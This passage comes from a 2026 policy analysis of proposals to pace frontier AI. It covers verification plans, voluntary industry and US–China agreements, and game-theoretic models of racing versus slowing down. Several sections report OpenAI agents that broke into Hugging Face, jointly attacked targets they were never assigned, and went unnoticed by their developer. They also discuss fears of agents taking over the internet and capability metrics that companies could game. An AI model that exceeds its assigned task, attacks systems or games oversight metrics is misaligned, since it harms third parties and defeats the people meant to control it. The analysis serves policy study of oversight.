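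Slowing down badly can also use up political support. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a well-run ten-year slowdown a 95% chance of a great future, a crude one based only on harsh compute limits 50%, and no slowdown 20%. These are one person's guesses, but the team's war games illustrate the concern. In about two of the ten or so games that began with a deal like Plan A, crude compute limits left little room for safety research. A new government then lifted the limits and raced, and people lost control of AI.

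Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before approaching China. These companies use perhaps half their compute for research and training, and he would cap that share at 20%. He guesses this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. It would also slow progress in China, whose companies learn from American ones.

### Preparation without a commitment to slow down

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published a more cautious plan in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research. IFP thinks the danger is uncertain but serious enough to justify preparation. It does not recommend slowing down now or promising to do so later.

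Under IFP's proposal, experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Kokotajlo's cap is similar, but it would apply immediately and to every leading company.

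IFP chose its 23 recommendations to be worthwhile even if fully automated AI research never arrives. They include better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body.

IFP's most relevant proposals for a future treaty concern verification, a field in which it says barely 50 people work worldwide. It proposes that a consortium of government and industry build test clusters and eventually a data centre that outsiders could check. It also proposes a competition in which teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat.

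IFP would also tighten chip controls on China while Washington and Beijing worked on common guidelines. That may give Washington more time, but it leaves the hardest bargaining for later. Friedman argues that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment, while Washington would reject one that helped China catch up. Plan A favours China on this question, which may be why its authors' individual estimates of its chance of happening range from only 3% to 15%.

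### What preparation costs

The technical work is cheap by the industry's standards. Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that each new data centre would cost an extra 0.1% to 1%. Five American companies may spend $700 billion or more on infrastructure in 2026. If the extra cost applied to all of that spending, it would come to between $0.7 billion and $7 billion.

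Two reports support spending the money early. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with certain preparations, checking an AI agreement should be no harder than the nuclear inspections states have managed successfully. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, finds that research now could reduce the cost and security worries of later agreements. But Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, core work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring has not begun or is behind schedule.

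The political drawbacks are larger. Chipmakers would lose some sales, companies would have to disclose information they prefer to keep secret, and armed forces might have to reveal where they keep their chips. Barnett describes the drawbacks as relatively small, which is fair for research and reporting but less so for limits on who may buy chips.

### Whether "prepare now" means "decide later"

A government could adopt all of these measures and still keep postponing the decision to use them. Barnett says there may be no clear warning before a point of no return, so a government that waits for a warning may act too late. IFP's thresholds would help only if experts could define them in time, and Barnett doubts that anyone yet understands AI well enough to set clear red lines. Even if experts did define the thresholds, the government would not have promised to act when a company crossed one.

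In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), MIRI's treaty drafters advise against merely keeping the option of a shutdown open, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. They still work on plans to keep that option open in case governments will accept nothing stronger.

Preparation doesn't have to cause delay, since a treaty signed tomorrow would need the same chip registers and monitors. But time is tight. Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 50% chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare. On that estimate, governments that began serious work in early 2027 would finish between early 2028 and early 2029. Starting a year later could leave them without working monitors when they needed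 them.

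## Limited deals and restraint without a treaty, autumn 2026

Some smaller arrangements can be made before monitoring technology is ready, and companies and governments made or proposed several between July and December 2026. None of those in force limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build it. They could still reduce the danger if they made rivals more willing to slow down voluntarily.

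| Arrangement | Who is bound | To what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement, July | Nobody | Signers ask Washington to support work on ways to slow AI | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic, with a promise from OpenAI to follow | Giving outside evaluators the access an employee has | The evaluators |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Nobody | Leaders ask for testing, common standards and perhaps a new institution | Nobody |
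| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | The two governments | Exchanging views and opening a line for AI incidents | Only the two governments |
| White House accord, September | Six American companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Each company's auditor and board |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November | The two leaders, by an American account | Keeping humans involved in major military action | Nobody |
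| OpenAI's capability limits, November | Nobody yet | Showing adequate safeguards before passing each limit | Not settled |

The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the names of some of these deals overstate what they contain.

### What the companies asked for and promised

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI's abilities enough for safety work to keep up. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, expecting that the world might eventually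 need to pace AI, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

They turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

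Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together to attack targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

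Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei expects this to need government help, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
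- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and by November it had begun working with some. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed pacing, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This approach would do little about automated AI research, because a company can run it on models it never releases.

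Neither superpower welcomed the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Chinese objection has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while seeking China's cooperation.

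Some companies had already promised to stop under certain conditions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. In its safety policies, OpenAI also pledges to pause development if a model reaches "critical" risk, until it can build better controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

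Each company decides for itself whether the condition in its promise has been met, so a competitor cannot count on the promise when planning its next model. For example, several outside experts thought the break-in at Hugging Face might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though it did deactivate the unreleased model involved and restrict researchers' access to it.

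### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that the monitoring works and send their reports to a committee of independent directors.

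The outside auditor is the most useful part, since AI companies otherwise do much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method. One company could therefore pass an easy audit while another failed a hard one, and outsiders might not be able to tell that the audits differed.

Trump called the pledges "morally binding", according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signers as saying that it might make sense to turn the pledges into law as the technology develops. Amodei's November essay proposes such a law. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own improvement completely.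 The accord has no speed limits, so a company could comply with it fully and still race.

### What governments agreed

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

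Hindustan Times points out that the signatories did not define any thresholds or create the institution. They also did not ask for a slowdown. They are a poor start for the middle-power coalition that Amadori and colleagues want. Even if the whole EU counts, the signatories have roughly 25% of world GDP but only about 9% of its population, less than half of what that agreement would need to take effect. Japan and South Korea stayed out, so the group lacks the main makers of high-bandwidth memory. In November, Canada joined other governments in a further statement. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, opens with their common interest in AI that is safe, secure and widely available.

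The United States and China made their own arrangement four days after the Call. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had prepared for the agreement in about eight hours of talks with China's vice premier, He Lifeng.

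Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both superpowers knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but nobody has agreed on what counts as an AI incident. For example, if an American model broke into a Chinese company's computer systems during a test, Washington might regard it as an embarrassing accident and Beijing as an attack. A quick call could help a great deal, but only if the American government knew about the break-in and chose to admit it.

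Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only major military operations. The broad version would affect drones and air defences that react within seconds, most of which the narrow version would not cover.

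No written statement from the talks mentions this understanding, according to VOA. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation would still count as "involved". The understanding may nevertheless make it harder for either government to justify automating a decision to start a war, which is one of the ways an AI race could turn violent.

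### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and that companies be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

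Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because such training can make a model more useful without making it much better at predicting text.

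If Kaplan is right, a company could comply with the limit while its models became far more dangerous. But the exchange produced figures that a competitor could compare with its own. Neither the accord nor the US–China dialogue requires such figures.

### When it pays to slow down

These deals have almost no means of enforcement, so their value depends on whether the parties want to slow down anyway. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, work out when two profit-seeking companies would choose to slow down. They suggest the results might also apply to the United States and China.

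In the model, each company chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. The safety level, which is the capability that researchers and institutions know how to handle, rises at a constant rate g. If g is 0.5, a year of safety work makes half a year of full-speed progress safe.

There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the safety level. Once it goes above that level, both companies face a yearly risk of disaster, which economists call a hazard. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever one caused it.

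Two numbers describe the rivalry. One unit of a company's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and one unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a rate β. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. Their profits grow at α − β a year if both race and at g(α − β) if both keep pace with the safety level. Racing therefore gives them extra growth of

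(1 − g)(α − β)

a year, in exchange for the risk of losing everything. Joint pacing is at least as good for both when the hazard is at least this large.

When the hazard is constant, this comparison does not depend on the discount rate r, which measures how much less a company values later profits. Pacing is then worth the company's current profits times 1/(r − g(α − β)), and racing is worth those profits times 1/(r + hazard − (α − β)). If the hazard grows as the companies move further above the safety level, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

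With g at 0.5 and α − β at 0.04, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2% a year. In September, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of the decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. Spread evenly over four years, a 10% risk is about 2.6% a year, which is above the threshold.

But profit growth of 4% is modest for an AI company. If α − β were 0.30, the threshold would be 15%, and companies that share Hubinger's estimate of the danger would prefer to race. The model is biased toward racing in one respect, because it assumes companies care only about their own profits. Executives who also care about other people's deaths would accept pacing at a lower hazard.

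### Why both might race anyway

Even when joint pacing is better for both companies, neither can bring it about alone. Suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. If a company slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 5% a year, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. At a hazard between 2% and 5%, joint pacing and joint racing are therefore both stable: neither company gains by changing course alone. Above 5%, racing all the time stops being stable, because a company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

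Either outcome is possible over a wider range of hazards as β increases. Military rivals may have a β nearly as large as α, since one side's gain is largely the other's loss. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.09, joint pacing would be better for both at any hazard above 0.5%, but they could remain stuck in a race until the hazard reached 5%. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. In the original example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces them from 2% and 5% to 0.8% and 2%.

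Two companies that both start at the safety level can each hold the other to joint pacing by threatening to race forever if the other ever speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat is credible when the hazard is not too high, because a company's best response to a rival that races is then to race too. But as with the environmental treaties Barrett studied, the threat is weaker if both companies would rather renegotiate after one of them cheats.

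Pacing is harder to start when one side is ahead. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the follower always races until it catches up while the leader waits, and they pace together only after that. If the leader is already far above the safety level, it may prefer to race forever, since during a long wait it would forgo growth and remain exposed to the danger.

The model's path to restraint therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, as Plan A would. Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American companies needed to keep it. China would have little reason to accept pacing on those terms, because it would be agreeing to stay behind.

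### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Companies usually know what their rivals have released, but not what they are testing. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that a rival sees a new capability only after a fixed delay. A company that secretly races during the delay gains a lead it can keep even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. A longer delay makes secret racing more tempting.

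The table applies their formula to the example above, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 10% a year.

| Yearly hazard above the safety level | Can joint pacing last? | Longest delay it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | None |
| 2.1% | Yes | 5 months |
| 2.5% | Yes | 2.2 years |
| 3% | Yes | 4.8 years |
| 5% or more | Yes | Any length |

Rivals who only slightly prefer pacing need to see each other's progress within months, but they could tolerate long delays if they were much more afraid of AI. A government that can't open its laboratories to a rival might therefore do more for restraint by sharing convincing evidence of the danger.

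The model probably understates the harm from secrecy, because it treats a capability as dangerous only once the company deploys it. The OpenAI system that helped break into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. The model also assumes that after the delay each company sees exactly what the other has done. Monitors make mistakes, and if both companies had promised to race forever after any violation, one false alarm could end the restraint permanently.

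In earlier race models, such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's from 2016, developers chose their level of safety once, and knowing more about a rival's progress could increase the danger. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion because the companies in their model can respond to what they see.

### When a state would choose a moratorium

The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, published in May 2026, is about governments instead of companies, and each state chooses only once between pausing and racing. The result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be. In a simplified illustration, a state is sure to win if it races and gets nothing if both states pause. Racing gives it an 85% chance of a safe victory, worth 1, and a 15% chance of losing control, with a loss of C. It will prefer the pause only if C is more than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 times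 the value of winning. A government that expects a loss of control to mean human extinction might easily put C higher than that, while one that expects a serious but limited accident would not.

A pause is easier if the winner of a race would gain less, for instance because the loser could count on sharing the economic benefits. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because a race looks less attractive when neither side is sure it can win.

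Roussel and colleagues argue that growing fear of losing control is making a moratorium out of self-interest more plausible. They cite polls in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a 2023 letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, calling for a six-month pause. This is good evidence of what the public and researchers think, but the model is about governments, and Trump was still calling the alarm over AI a "hoax" in September.

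The states in the model choose only once, so it cannot show how they would detect cheating or respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh's model can, but it assumes that both sides know the true hazard. In practice each side acts on its own estimate, so whether pacing lasts depends on the less worried side. If the threshold were 2%, a government that put the hazard at 1% would still want to race, even if the other put it at 3%.

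### What the deals contribute

Both models require that the rivals share a serious fear of disaster. Public statements now suggest that the heads of American AI companies do. The US and Chinese governments are much less convinced. In November, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements to watch. Xi has said that both countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but has not offered to restrain Chinese companies. The US–China dialogue could help, since its stated purpose is to exchange views on the risks. A frank account of what happened at Hugging Face would probably do more to create a shared fear than another joint declaration.

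Embedded evaluators are the best answer to hidden progress, which is why Fudenberg and Koh recommend them. American companies sometimes keep their best models in-house for months. If evaluators worked at every company and could tell the others when one began to race, progress might stay hidden for only weeks. But the evaluators Amodei describes check whether a company follows its safety practices, and they wouldn't necessarily tell competitors how capable its next model is. The accord's auditors would reassure competitors even less, because they report to the company's own board.

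The United States and China have hardly any such visibility into each other. The incident channel would carry only what each government chose to disclose, which couldn't include incidents its companies hadn't noticed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Amodei's second step would leave out Chinese companies, and either country seems very unlikely to admit the other's evaluators on the basis of the current dialogue.

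The third requirement, a quick response, is the easiest for companies to meet. A company that sees a competitor speed up can put its own researchers and chips back to work within days, without needing permission. Governments would find it harder. The United States could tighten its chip controls, as it did on 16 November, but these take months or years to slow a rival, and China has no comparable leverage over American companies. The incident channel may be more useful for preventing a hasty response, because a government could use it to explain that an apparent attack was an accident.

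On this evidence, the autumn's arrangements could help American companies pace one another if evaluators could report more and Washington let the companies agree on limits. The arrangements slightly improve the two superpowers' chances of avoiding a war over a misunderstanding, but don't yet give either one a reason to stop racing.

### Whether they make racing respectable

Some critics think the deals do harm by making a race look responsible. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summarises the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". A company that has signed can tell customers, investors and legislators that it is dealing with the danger. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei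 called for pacing, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics, who fear that government limits would mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors.

Amodei replies in his November essay that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states would carry on. He therefore thinks a careful company at the frontier can do more good by showing that safer practices work, since recruits and customers then press its competitors to copy them. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI did too, which is some evidence for this. But this pressure spreads only practices that a company can adopt without falling behind. Slowing down is not one of them, and Amodei himself says it needs agreement across the industry.

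The objection applies more to the accord than to the arrangements with China. The US and Chinese governments were already racing, and a way to talk about accidents doesn't make that more acceptable to anyone. The accord could take the place of a law, especially under an administration whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralised international control of AI. But the accord's signers have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their safety work, so they will find it awkward to oppose a law requiring the same thing.

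Voluntary rules can also make stronger ones easier to agree on later. The Indian Express' essay on AI governance gives the example of cyberspace, where a UN group of experts that first met in 2004 produced 11 voluntary norms for states in 2015. The norms are still not binding, but they gave rivals a common vocabulary and a habit of consulting each other. They took 11 years to produce, far longer than would be available if Kokotajlo's forecast for fully automated AI research is right.
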